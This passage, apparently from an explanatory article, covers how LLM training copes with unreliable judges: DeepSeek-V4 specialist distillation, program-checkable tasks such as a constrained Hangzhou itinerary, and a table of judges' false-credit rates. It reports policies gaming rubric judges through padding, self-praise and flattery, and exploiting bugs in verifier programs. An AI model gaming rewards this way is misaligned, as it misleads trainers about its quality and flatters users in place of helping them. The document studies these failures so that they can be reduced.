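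DeepSeek-V4's training has a further step that separates the final model from the judge. The developers first train specialist models with reinforcement learning, then train the final model to imitate more than ten of them. This imitation replaces the combined reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-V3.2. With π for the final model, E₁ to E_N for the specialists and wᵢ for each specialist's weight, the quantity to minimise is

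w₁ × KL(π ‖ E₁) + … + w_N × KL(π ‖ E_N).

The final model writes its own responses, and training moves its word probabilities towards those of the specialists. This training doesn't directly reward new tricks that fool the judge, but it can pass on tricks the specialists have already learned. If a specialist in general chat has learned to open every answer by praising the question, it will give a low probability to answers that begin without praise, and the final model will learn to open with praise too.

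### Turning open-ended requests into checkable ones

Developers can also deal with an unreliable judge by using it less often. For DeepSeek-V3.2, they used an automatic agent to create tasks that look open-ended but that a program can check.

One of these is a request for a three-day trip from Hangzhou. The prompt sets conditions that can be checked without judging how enjoyable the itinerary sounds. No city, hotel, attraction or restaurant may appear twice. If the second night's hotel costs 800 yuan or more, that day's two restaurants must cost less than 350 yuan in total and each have a rating of at least 4.0, and the afternoon's attraction must cost less than 120 yuan.

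The agent collects data on the subject and builds tools to search it. It then writes a task, a solution and a program that verifies solutions. If its solution fails, it revises the solution or the program until the solution passes, then makes the task harder in steps. The developers kept only tasks that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments.

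A policy can't satisfy such a program with a confident tone or a long introduction, but it could still exploit an error in the program. The program also measures only what its author wrote into it, so an itinerary that meets every condition may still send the traveller back and forth across the city all day. The method therefore reduces reliance on judges, but they are still needed for qualities such as tone, tact or good writing.

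### Other projects and the cost of judging

DeepSeek's choices don't show what other developers do, and some may still use scalar models, alone or alongside generative ones. In work on rubrics outside DeepSeek, the judge is often trained. *AdvancedIF* (2025), a paper on following complex instructions over several turns of conversation, describes a method that generates rubrics, trains a judge to check responses against them and uses the judge to train the policy. It reports a significant improvement in instruction following, which measures usefulness rather than resistance to reward hacking.

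Policies have also exploited rubric judges in ordinary training, where nobody planted a bias. Wang and colleagues cite several projects that reported this, including Huang and colleagues (2025). The problems included excessive length, self-praise and a flattering tone. As with CHERRL's planted biases, self-written criteria would not necessarily remove these problems.

Cost also influences which judge developers choose. The first reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1 used 512 responses per step. At that batch size, 400 steps produce 204,800 responses. A scalar model processes each response once, while a generative judge that checks ten criteria separately has to give about two million verdicts. Mahmoud and colleagues note that weak judges remain common in rubric-based training partly because they are cheap.

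An inexpensive judge can still be a good one. Before choosing the judges for their training runs, Mahmoud and colleagues compared several candidates with the majority verdict of their three-model panel. The table shows, as shares of all criteria, how often each candidate agreed with the panel and how often it credited a criterion that the panel rejected.

| Judge | Agreement, medicine | Wrongly credited, medicine | Agreement, science | Wrongly credited, science |
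|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 93.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

GPT-OSS-20B has about a sixth as many parameters as GPT-OSS-120B but wrongly credited almost as few criteria. Qwen3-30B-A3B is larger than GPT-OSS-20B but wrongly credited roughly six times as many. A developer with a small budget could therefore gain a lot by measuring judges' false credits before training. The responses all came from a policy that had not yet trained against any of the judges, so the comparison doesn't show whether GPT-OSS-20B would stay as reliable as GPT-OSS-120B once a policy trains against it.
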